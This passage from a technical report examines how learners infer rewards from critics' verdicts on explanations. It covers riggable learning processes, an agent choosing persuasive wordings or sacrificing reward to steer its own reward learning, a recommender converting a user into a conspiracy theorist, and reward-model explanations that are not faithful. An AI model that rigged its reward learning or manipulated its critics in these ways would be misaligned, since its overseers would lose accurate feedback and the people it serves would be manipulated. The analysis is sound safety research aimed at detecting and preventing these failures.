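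ILV is more complicated because its posterior determines which explanations it shows. Its current beliefs influence how many questions are about dogs, and this influences which candidate fits best. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, study learners in this position. One example is a monopolist who believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, when the true relationship may be a curve. The line that fits best depends on which prices the monopolist has tried, and the monopolist uses the line to choose those prices. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, each choice is optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs are the best fit to the data those choices produce. The monopolist may also never settle on a single price.

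The theory requires that at least one candidate gives every possible observation a positive probability. The hard likelihood can violate this because each candidate assigns some verdicts zero probability. If no candidate is correct, an accurate critic may eventually rule out all of them. The soft likelihood avoids this, but it can leave the learner certain of a wrong reward without any visible sign of trouble.

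A designer can look for such trouble by checking how well the winning candidate predicts the individual verdicts. In the example with dogs and cyclists, about 19 of the 64 questions concern cyclists, and A predicts that the answers will be evenly split. The critic would answer about 17 of them the same way. If A were right, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand times. The posterior can't reveal this problem, because it only compares A with B, and B fits even worse. The check requires enough questions about cyclists, so the designer should reserve some questions for randomly chosen features instead of using the posterior to choose them all.

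## What if the agent influences the critic or the critic changes its mind?

So far this report has treated the critic as a fixed source of evidence who may make mistakes, but not because of anything the system does. A system that acts while it learns may be able to affect the verdicts it learns from. People also change what they want, sometimes because someone asked them about it.

### Learning processes that an agent can push

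In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it. Their running example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor one gives a reward of 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever reward function that parent names.

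A learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. The environment μ determines what each parent would answer, and ξ is the agent's prior over environments. The process is **uninfluenceable** if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments, without reference to the agent's actions, such that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

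The agent can then only find out which environment it is in. A process is **unriggable** if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same for every policy π:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h) \ \text{ does not depend on } \pi, \qquad e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$$

This must also hold from every point partway through a history. Otherwise the process is riggable. The child's process can be any of these, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

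| The child's belief | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on which career is a coin toss | ½ | ½ | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | ½ | ½ | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | 1 | 0 | riggable |

When each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the parents may disagree, and then the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the career. No fact about the environment determines which reward function is right, so the process is influenceable. But the child can't tell in advance which parent would give the easier answer, so it can't deliberately steer the result.

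A riggable process can make an agent sacrifice reward. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker reward function, compared with 1 under the doctor reward function after asking the father. Yet asking the father is better according to both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions leads the agent to make one.

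An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a point if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability ½, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, if we allow a large enough set of environments. But the counterpart can contain reward functions that nobody had in mind. In the example with separate coin tosses, one such function is 1½ times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

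Their remedy is to define the right reward by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone *will* write in an envelope, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it is instead told to maximise what that person *would have* written had nobody switched it on. In a small grid world where both parents would tell the agent to become a doctor, the ordinary agent avoided asking them. It therefore remained half-convinced that it should be a banker and went for the money, which gave it an apparent reward of 4.9 but a true reward of −0.1. The counterfactual agent, whose default was to ask the mother, went straight for the stethoscope and got a reward of 0.9.

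### A wording that critics approve either way

Explanations give an agent a similar opening. Suppose candidates A and B each have a probability of 0.5, and the system explains A. The learner assumes that the critic approves with probability 0.8 if A is the intended reward and 0.2 if it isn't, so approval raises A to 0.8 and rejection lowers it to 0.2. Now the agent finds a wording that critics approve 90 percent of the time whether A is right or wrong. The expected posterior is

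$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

although the verdict contains no information about A. If ten such verdicts include nine approvals, the learner's odds for A are 4⁸, or about 65,000:1.

An expected rise from 0.5 to 0.74 breaks the rule that a Bayesian learner's belief shouldn't shift on average, which is known as conservation of expected evidence:

$$P(A) = P(\text{approve})\,P(A \mid \text{approve}) + P(\text{reject})\,P(A \mid \text{reject})$$

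Under the learner's own assumptions, the approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the average posterior is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which equals the prior. The average posterior is 0.74 only because the real approval rate is 0.9, which the learner's likelihood does not allow for.

A likelihood that models the wording v removes the gain. Critics approve with probability 0.9 under both candidates, so

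$$P(A \mid \text{approve}, v) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.5$$

and a rejection leaves the belief at 0.5 as well. If the wording sways critics only partly, so that they approve 90 percent of right explanations and 60 percent of wrong ones, approval raises A to 0.6 and rejection lowers it to 0.2. Approvals then make up 75 percent of verdicts, and the average is again 0.5. To estimate such rates, a designer could show critics the same wording for rewards that are already known to be right or wrong.

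We saw earlier that a learner can choose its questions as selectively as it likes if it stores them with the answers. That result requires the likelihood to be correct for every question the learner might ask, but an agent that searches for approval will tend to find the questions for which the likelihood is most wrong.

Whether an agent has a reason to search depends on how it values its plans. Suppose that acting on A yields a reward of 10 if A is intended and nothing otherwise, while acting on B yields 1 if B is intended. An agent that scores its plans by the posterior it expects to hold values the plain wording at 5 and the persuasive one at 7.4. It would therefore give up 1 unit of reward, whether A or B is intended, to use the persuasive wording, and its true expected reward would fall from 5 to 4. ILV gives an agent little opportunity to do this because it computes feature scores with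 a fixed formula, but a system that explains itself in sentences has many wordings to choose from.

A commenter on *Uncertainty about one's utility function* wonders whether an agent could use the conservation rule as a check, disregarding apparent evidence that subtle coercion would predictably produce. Here the check would work, since a predicted approval rate of 90 percent doesn't fit a model that implies 50. It wouldn't catch a wording so confusing that critics approve 20 percent of right explanations and 80 percent of wrong ones. The overall approval rate is then 50 percent and the average posterior stays at 0.5, so nothing looks rigged. But as in the chess example, the agent's belief moves in the wrong direction, falling on average to 0.32 when A is right and rising to 0.68 when A is wrong.

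### Does a fixed true reward remove the problem?

Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that choosing a prior over preferences is the easy part, and that almost all the difficulty is in the "bridging law" that connects what people do to what they want. In the comments, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that one standard set-up rules out rigging. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game, a person knows the reward, a system does not, and both try to maximise it. Because the true reward is fixed by construction, an optimal policy must treat behaviour as Bayesian evidence about that reward and respect conservation of expected evidence. A policy that rigs its own learning violates this conservation, so it can't be optimal.

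Shah traces rigging to a design that separates an estimator, which infers the reward, from a controller, which acts. The controller can then learn something that the estimator doesn't take into account. In the wording example, the estimator uses 0.8 and 0.2 while the controller has learned that critics will approve 90 percent of the time. Shah's alternative is to choose the whole policy by its expected reward under the *prior*. By that standard, acting on A has an expected reward of 5 with either wording, so the persuasive one has no advantage. Shah accepts that a system with a wrong model of people will learn wrong things. It might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it and, when they ask for more, conclude that they do, but it wouldn't give them heroin *in order to* reach that conclusion.

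Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. A capable system can predict, without giving anyone heroin, that people refuse it when asked beforehand and want more once they have had it. If the system must also assume that people know their own reward, it has to find a reward function that fits both facts. In one such function, heroin is bad for people who were asked first and good for people who got it first. Forcing heroin on someone is then the optimal policy, with no conflict between the estimator and the controller.

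He also argues that calling the reward "fixed" rules out very little. An ordinary reward function might count an operation as good only if the patient consents, which gives an agent maximising it a reason to get consent by whatever means the function allows. It seems fine to persuade someone to try strawberries they will come to love, but not to force heroin on them. For a very powerful system, arguing and forcing may be nearly the same thing, so somebody has to build human judgements about the difference into the bridging law.

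The disagreement shrank. Armstrong added a note saying he had misunderstood Shah, and Shah explained that his claim covered only rigging relative to the game's own prior, not safety in general. Armstrong agreed that an agent can't rig a process whose prior and updates concern things beyond its influence, but he still warned that some processes only look like this. For example, "Start at 50-50 between cake and death, and update on what the programmer says" resembles Bayesian learning, but the agent can rig it by getting the programmer to say "death".

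Shah's argument is sound, but it requires a likelihood that correctly describes how the critic responds to everything the agent could do. ILV's hard likelihood doesn't do this when the agent can persuade the critic, because it treats an approval obtained by persuasion as equally conclusive evidence about the reward as an honest one.

Even a correct model does not remove all influence. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes a user choosing between computing nodes with an assistant's help. On a later choice, the type of node she prefers will be worth 10 and the other type nothing. If she simply picks her favourite from whatever she sees, the assistant's best policy is to interfere with what she sees, because her choice then reveals which type she prefers. The interference benefits her, and the assistant has no incentive to push her answer either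 way, but it still influences what information she gets.

### Critics who are still learning

A critic's verdicts can also change because the critic gets better at judging, even though the intended reward stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) analyses a predictor that observes a person who is still learning to act well. For example, a film viewer might try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. The predictor observes the viewer's choices but not the resulting rewards, which only the viewer sees.

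One version of their model assumes that the person has no regret in the long run. Regret is the reward lost, over T rounds, by not having taken the best action throughout:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R^*(a_t) \le f(T)$$

R\* is the true reward function, a_t is the action in round t, and f(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, a very simple predictor does well by always guessing that the person's last action is the best one. Acting on its guesses loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. If f(T) is √T, that is at most 101 over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.01 per round.

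The predictor can't learn the rest of the reward function this way. Someone who always takes the same action has no regret if that action is the only good one or if all actions are equally good. Whichever reward function the predictor guesses, its total error can grow in proportion to T. This is reward ambiguity again, and waiting for the person to improve doesn't reduce it.

The other version assumes that the person keeps making informative mistakes. They choose action a with probability proportional to exp(βR̂_t(a)), where R̂_t is their current estimate of the reward. It also assumes that the total error in R̂_t grows more slowly than T. The predictor counts how often the person has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the choice probabilities, and solves for the reward. If the person's total error is about √T, the predictor's is slightly larger, so its average error still goes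 to zero.

Suppose β = 1 and stopping is worth 1 more than driving on. A person can't tell the two apart for the first 100 rounds and chooses at random, then chooses to stop 73 percent of the time. On average, the predictor's estimate of the difference is about 0.89 after 1,000 rounds and 0.99 after 10,000. The early mistakes stay in the record but affect the estimate less as more choices are added, and the same can happen with a critic's early misjudgements under a soft likelihood.

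The guarantee requires a known β and becomes very weak when some actions are rare. For the second kind of person, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a predictor can also match this person's choices or find their best action at a good rate. They note that knowing the best action in one environment may be of little use in another. The results are purely theoretical and concern actions, not verdicts on explanations.

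### Critics who form their preferences while answering

All of this assumes a true reward that exists before anyone asks about it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, draw on psychological research suggesting that in unfamiliar situations people construct preferences more than they reveal them. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), tries to help with the construction:

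1. It groups recorded behaviour into clusters and shows the user one example from each. The user says whether the example fits a value such as respect, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The user responds to both.
3. If this changes the user's mind, they go back and revise their answers.
4. Once the user's view is stable, the system asks about the examples it is least sure of.
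5. A language model that has the whole conversation as context then judges new behaviour.

In one study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. Each person then labelled 50 scenarios. In the orchard study, IRDA's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 68 percent, compared with 59 percent for a similar system without the reflective dialogue. In the car study, plain accuracy was 65 percent with the dialogue and 53 percent without it. Small neural networks trained on 30 of a person's labels reached 59 percent in the orchard study but 79 percent in the car study. The dialogue was therefore most useful where people disagreed and labels were few.

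Only seven of the 21 people and one of the nine went back to revise their answers, though many said in interviews that their definitions had developed. Several participants in the orchard study reconsidered what respect meant after reading the system's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be one. But people labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, so the score measures agreement with views that the system had helped to shape. A system that steered people towards features it could easily recognise would also score well. The experiment can't distinguish such steering from helping people work out what they already cared about.

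Reviewing outputs can have this effect even without suggestions. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that people needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. It calls the resulting changes "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports similar changes and raises the question of how many are genuine and how many are reactions to the particular outputs people happened to see. Similarly, REVEALE's critic may first think about lone dogs when reading a low score for dogs.

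Some drift is just a change in strictness, which is easier to correct. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of language models that had not changed. For 18 such models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, but only 0.19 points remained after subtracting the trend on pairs that did not include the model. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) similarly corrects for drift by having scientists rate the same control ideas in both waves of a study. Automated critics need the same check because a new model version or a stricter scoring prompt can change their scores too, as *Who Drifted* (2026) illustrates.

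REVEALE could repeat a few fixed explanations in every round. If the critic has become harsher about all of them, a rejection of the MAP reward is weaker evidence than before. If the critic has become harsher only about explanations that neglect dogs, what the critic wants has probably changed, and subtracting the added harshness would discard the evidence of that change.

### What convergence means when the target moves

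A posterior that multiplies the likelihoods of all past verdicts adapts slowly when the intended reward changes. Suppose a critic who is right 80 percent of the time wants A for 50 verdicts and then switches to B. Each verdict multiplies the odds of A over B by 4 or ¼, so after the first 50 verdicts the odds are typically 4³⁰:1. It takes about 50 more verdicts to bring them back to even.

The learner can instead discount old evidence, for example by multiplying the log-odds by 0.9 before each new verdict. The odds for A then level off at around 4,000:1, and after the switch B typically becomes more probable than A within seven verdicts. But the posterior never concentrates completely, even if the critic never changes. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) uses a sharper cutoff and compares a trainer's scores only within five-second windows, assuming that the trainer's standard stays constant within each window.

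When the critic's preferences change, convergence can mean tracking, where the learner makes few mistakes relative to the number of changes. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if preferences switch at most K times, a learner that corrects itself after its first error following each switch makes a number of mistakes at most proportional to K. A learner that never uses feedback can make mistakes in proportion to the total number of rounds. The proof assumes that one piece of feedback reveals the right action, but a ranking of two explanations reveals far less.

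To track a changing reward, the agent must also ask questions that can reveal a change. *PREFER* (2026) summarises product reviews for individual users. In its simulations, the learned preference followed the user's shifting preference with a lag, and a version that chose its material partly at random recovered better than one that did not. *PEARL* (2026) argues that preferences usually settle after a period of change, and found in simulation that exploring during that period led to better results afterwards. If preferences do settle, the posterior can eventually concentrate in the ordinary sense, but on the reward the critic ended up with.

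The critic's current reward may not be the right one to aim for if the agent helped to create it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. An agent that maximises Bob's reward at each moment gets −100 the first time it shows him one and +100 every time after that. Over three steps or more, its best policy is to convert him. Tracking Bob's reward perfectly would not prevent this, because the agent would convert him even if it knew exactly what he wanted at every step.

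Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a flaw in each. These are five of them:

| Whose reward counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | The system holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
| The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Only the person the system produced gets to judge it |
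| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't help people improve on that |
| Every version of the person that could come about | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

The last target requires that every possible version of the person find the outcome at least as good as if the system had done nothing. It would allow a tutor to change a student's mind if the student would approve both before and after. Bob's two versions want opposite things, so the only policy that meets the requirement is to leave him alone.

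## Can explanations update beliefs about language models' rewards?

Developers train most chatbots partly with a reward model, a program that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number for how good the answer is. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer people prefer, and fit the reward model's scores to these preferences with the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Reward ambiguity arises here too. If the longer answer is also the more accurate one in every recorded pair, a reward for length fits the rankings as well as a reward for accuracy.

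A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that computes a weighted sum of internal features, so its score has the linear form w·φ. Because φ consists of thousands of unnamed features, nobody could say whether the 812th weight, for example, should be higher. A critic who knew the right weights could in theory correct them with a single gradient, but in practice critics need explanations in words, such as "this reward model prefers answers that admit uncertainty".

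### Explanations that need not follow from the reward

A gradient is calculated from the reward function, so it can't misdescribe that function. But a written explanation comes from a language model that has learned to write plausible text and might write the same explanation whatever the reward was. Suppose a reward model favours length, but the explainer writes "it prefers accurate answers", and a critic who wants accuracy approves. ILV then keeps the reward model that favours length and rules out every candidate that the explainer describes differently.

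An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the decision. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) measures this by comparing each input feature's estimated influence on a model's decision with its estimated influence on the explanation. On a large benchmark, faithfulness was mostly unrelated to how well the models did their tasks, so a capable model's explanations aren't necessarily trustworthy. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of their written reasoning.

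### A posterior without explanations

One way around the problem is to infer the reward from behaviour alone and keep track of the remaining uncertainty. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models with 70 million to about a billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier's score as the true reward. On a set of risky prompts, 12 to 26 percent of the original models' answers were toxic, and for most models the training reduced this to 2 percent or less. The auditing method must infer the reward without access to the classifier. It uses pairs of short answers to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from the retrained copy, and treats the retrained copy's answer as the preferred one.

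The auditor's belief about the weights w is a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance for each weight. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so a program searches for the Gaussian closest to it. The pairs arrive in five equal rounds, and the posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next.

With the largest model, the variances shrank in every round. Bou and colleagues regard this as direct evidence that ambiguity is falling, and would take any growth as a sign of conflicting data. But for the best-fitting Gaussian, the new variance of weight j satisfies

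$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{new}}^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{j,\text{old}}^2} + \alpha^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\bigl[p_i(1-p_i)\bigr]\,(\Delta\phi_{ij})^2$$

Here Δφ_ij is the difference between the two answers of pair i on feature j, p_i is the predicted probability of the recorded preference, and α is the confidence placed in the preferences. (The formula isn't in the paper, but it follows from the model.) No term in the sum can be negative, so the variances can't grow, whichever answers are preferred. Conflicting pairs tend to make the variances shrink faster, because they keep p_i near ½, where p_i(1 − p_i) is largest. A shrinking posterior therefore doesn't show that the auditor is approaching the right reward. The inferred reward also ranked pairs more accurately with each round, and its probabilities became better calibrated, which is more informative.

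The auditor's uncertainty estimates also indicate where its inferred reward is unreliable. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the uncertainty about the resulting answers rose, as it should. Across answers, the variance of the inferred reward correlated at 0.989 with distance from the training data. Much of this correlation probably follows from the form of the model. The variance of a score is the sum of σ_j²φ_j² over all features, and the features average zero in the training data, so an answer far from that data will have a large variance almost automatically.

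The most demanding check was to train the original model on the inferred reward. With the reward inferred after one round of evidence, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which the reward did not penalise. The model gave fluent answers when trained on the rewards from rounds two to five, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

None of these steps uses explanations. In principle, the auditor could multiply its posterior by P(C|w), the probability of a critic's verdicts C given the weights w. This would be difficult because the auditor's weights, like a reward model's, apply to internal features that a critic can't read.

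### Editing answers to test an explanation

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, explain reward models in words and check each explanation by experiment:

1. A reward model scores two answers to the same prompt.
2. An explainer, which is a separate language model, reads both answers and names a behaviour that may account for the higher score, such as "answers the question directly".
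3. Another language model adds this behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored one, changing as little else as possible.
4. The reward model scores the edited answers. The explanation passes if the first score has risen and the second has fallen.

The explainer first learns to imitate explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 4,825 pairs of answers. It then generates several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs, and the test sorts these into passes and failures. A method called direct preference optimisation uses both groups to make explanations like those that passed more likely. Once trained, the explainer no longer needs the edits.

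He and colleagues evaluated this on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. These are the success rates for a reward model called FsfairX and an explainer built on Qwen3-4B, a small open language model:

| Source of the explanations | Score rises when added | Score falls when removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.44% | 28.33% | 21.05% |
| GPT-4o | 45.64% | 43.51% | 35.57% |
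| Explainer before feedback | 45.00% | 42.46% | 32.33% |
| Explainer after feedback | 65.33% | 58.55% | 48.44% |

Feedback from the reward model clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed. This was the best result among nine combinations of reward model and explainer, whose success rates after feedback ranged from 38 to 48 percent.

The test is also fairly lenient, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If a behaviour had no effect and each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of such explanations would pass both checks. The edits can also change more than the named behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is "Why are waves always on land?" and the explanation is that the better answer invites the user to say which type of wave they mean. To add this invitation, the editing program replaced an irrelevant question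 about waves on the moon. The score rose from −4.2 to −1.7, but some of the increase may have come from removing that question. Such cases may be uncommon, since two language models that graded a sample of edits gave them average marks above 9 out of 10 for making only the intended change.

An explanation can describe a real difference between two answers without identifying the cause of the scores. He and colleagues gave another language model each explanation and asked which answer fitted it better. After feedback, the model picked the higher-scored answer 91.56 percent of the time. Many explanations therefore named a behaviour that the higher-scored answer showed more of, but failed when an edit isolated that behaviour. For example, the longer answer in a pair may also be friendlier, and only an edit can show which property the reward model responds to.

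### The reward model as critic

In this test the reward model takes the critic's place. Persuasive wording can't sway it as it might a human critic, because it scores the edited answers and never reads the explanation. But its scores are a function of the reward the system already has, so they add no information about what anyone wants. They show whether an explanation is faithful to the learned reward, which may not be the intended one.

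In one example from the paper, the prompt asks for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. One answer works through the steps and arrives at 24, and the other just gives 4. The reward model scores them 4.8 and 2.4, respectively. The generated explanation is that the reward model favours step-by-step answers. Both checks support this, since adding steps raises the score by 1.3 and removing them lowers it by 3.6. The explanation passes the test, but the reward model is still giving a high score to a wrong solution because it shows its working. The system needs an objection from someone who cares about the right answer to learn that this is a fault.

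We can estimate how much such an objection, or an approval, is worth when some explanations are false. Suppose a fraction f of explanations is true. Critics approve a true explanation 90 percent of the time if the reward is the intended one and 10 percent if it isn't. False explanations sound sensible, so critics approve 90 percent of them in either case. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{intended})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{not intended})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1f + 0.9(1-f)}$$

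If every explanation is true, an approval favours the reward by 9:1. If the share of true explanations, f, is 0.48, roughly the success rate after feedback, the ratio falls to 1.7:1, and at f = 0.32 it is 1.4:1. At these two values of f, a rejection is stronger evidence, at 4.8:1 and 3.6:1 against the reward, because false explanations in this example rarely lead to one. Using the success rate as an estimate of f is crude, but a learner that ignored f would be badly overconfident in rewards that critics had approved.

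He and colleagues do use human preferences when they repair reward models with the explanations. They looked for pairs where the reward model disagreed with people and the explanation passed both checks. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, a language model condensed these explanations into six suspected biases, including padding, formal wording and repeating the user's details back to them. GPT-4o then rewrote answers that people had rejected so that each showed one of the biases. In a second pass, GPT-4o kept only the pairs where the preferred answer was still better in substance. He and colleagues trained each reward model on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

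| Benchmark | Reward model | Original | Ordinary pairs only | With targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardHackBench | FsfairX | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| | RM-Mistral | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| | Skywork | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| JudgeBiasBench | FsfairX | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| | RM-Mistral | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| | Skywork | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |
| JudgeBench | FsfairX | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 |
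| | RM-Mistral | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 |
| | Skywork | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 |

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability to judge answers. On RewardHackBench, more than half of the improvement came from extra training of any kind. The targeted pairs added about 3 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and almost nothing for Skywork. They added more on JudgeBiasBench, 4 to 5 points for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. JudgeBench scores changed little, though they fell slightly for two of the three models.

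Of these methods, this one is closest to REVEALE's loop, since an explanation shows what is wrong with a reward and new evidence corrects it. But people had only ranked answers and never judged an explanation. Language models decided which explained behaviours counted as biases. Like ReCouPLe, the method produces a single reward model instead of a posterior.

### Training examples as explanations

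An explanation can also consist of the data behind a score. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start from a bad answer ȳ that a trained language model gives to a prompt x̄. The model probably gives this answer because the reward model scores it highly, so they search for the ranked pairs responsible for the high score. They try to write the answer's features as a weighted average of differences between preferred and rejected answers in the training data:

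$$\phi(\bar x, \bar y) = \sum_i \omega_i\,\bigl(\phi(x_i, y_i^{+}) - \phi(x_i, y_i^{-})\bigr), \qquad \omega_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

The score is a weighted sum of the features, so it splits across the pairs with the same weights. If one pair has a score difference of 2 and a weight of 0.75, and another has a difference of 1 and a weight of 0.25, the bad answer scores 1.75. The program adds the most similar pairs one at a time until the average is possible. If no combination of pairs can reproduce the features exactly, the program explains the nearest point that a combination can reproduce.

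Liu and colleagues then make the reward model unlearn the pairs they have found and retrain the language model on the prompts that had bad answers, while keeping it close to its old behaviour on the rest. They used 500 validation prompts for each task. In dialogue with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, a separate reward model preferred the trained model to its starting point on 68.3 percent of new test prompts before the repair and 76.4 percent after it. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 68.0 and 78.5 percent. On the prompts that had bad answers, the repaired models beat the unrepaired ones 69 to 81 percent of the time across all tasks and judges. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are faithful. But their main comparisons don't include a model that unlearned randomly chosen pairs, so some of the gain could come from the extra training on difficult prompts.

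These explanations depend on the recordings by construction, so the independence condition that lets REVEALE use P(C|R) instead of P(C|D,R) fails. Two identical reward models that had learned from different pairs would receive different explanations, and the critic's verdict on an explanation is partly a verdict on the data. If the critic approves a ranked pair for the same reasons that produced the ranking, treating the approval as new evidence would count those reasons twice. An objection can add information. Suppose the pair favours reward A over reward B by 2.7:1. If the critic says the ranking was recorded carelessly and means nothing, the learner should remove the pair's factor, which returns the odds to 1:1. If the critic says the ranking is the wrong way round, the learner should reverse the factor, which gives 1:2.7.

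Unlearning doesn't distinguish between these two cases. It lowers the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded ranking, and each step moves the weights in the same direction as training on the opposite ranking would. If it continues long enough, it will reverse a pair that the critic only wanted to discard. Liu and colleagues also use a reward model, with a threshold set by human evaluation, to mark the *answers* as bad, but they don't ask anyone whether the pairs are wrong. A pair that misleads the system on one prompt may be sound for others.

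### Preferences put in by training

We could ask a language model what it prefers instead of relying on a separate explainer. Checking its reply requires knowing its true preferences, which is possible if a researcher has trained them in. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes like ceiling height and square footage. They then trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

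This is reward inference with a known answer. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights each model had learned by fitting a logistic regression to its new choices, which amounts to the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward. They then asked the model, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighting each attribute. Because the conversations were separate, the model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. It also couldn't guess them from common sense, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

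The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without the preference training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so the models weren't simply guessing. When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Correlations for preferences that the researchers hadn't trained in also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation they know of for people is about 0.80. They leave open whether the models introspect at all, since training on the choices may simply have taught them to give matching reports. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related method, in which researchers train one add-on module to make many altered versions of a model describe how they have changed,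 and then attach it to a version that wasn't used to train it.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models of several sizes. The two studies share a design and an author, so they aren't fully independent. After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between its choices and the intended weights, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. By step 3,000 these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

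### A likelihood for self-reports

These correlations suggest a likelihood for what a model reports. Measure each actual weight w and each reported weight v in standard deviations from its average, and treat both as normally distributed. A correlation of r then means that

$$v \mid w \sim \mathcal{N}(r w,\ 1 - r^2)$$

After hearing the report, the best estimate of the weight is rv, with a variance of 1 − r² where it was 1 before. The chance that the report has the right sign is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. Applied to the measured correlations, this gives:

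| Model | Correlation r | Remaining variance | Chance of the right sign | Odds from the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, step 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 58% | 1.4:1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.71 | 68% | 2.1:1 |
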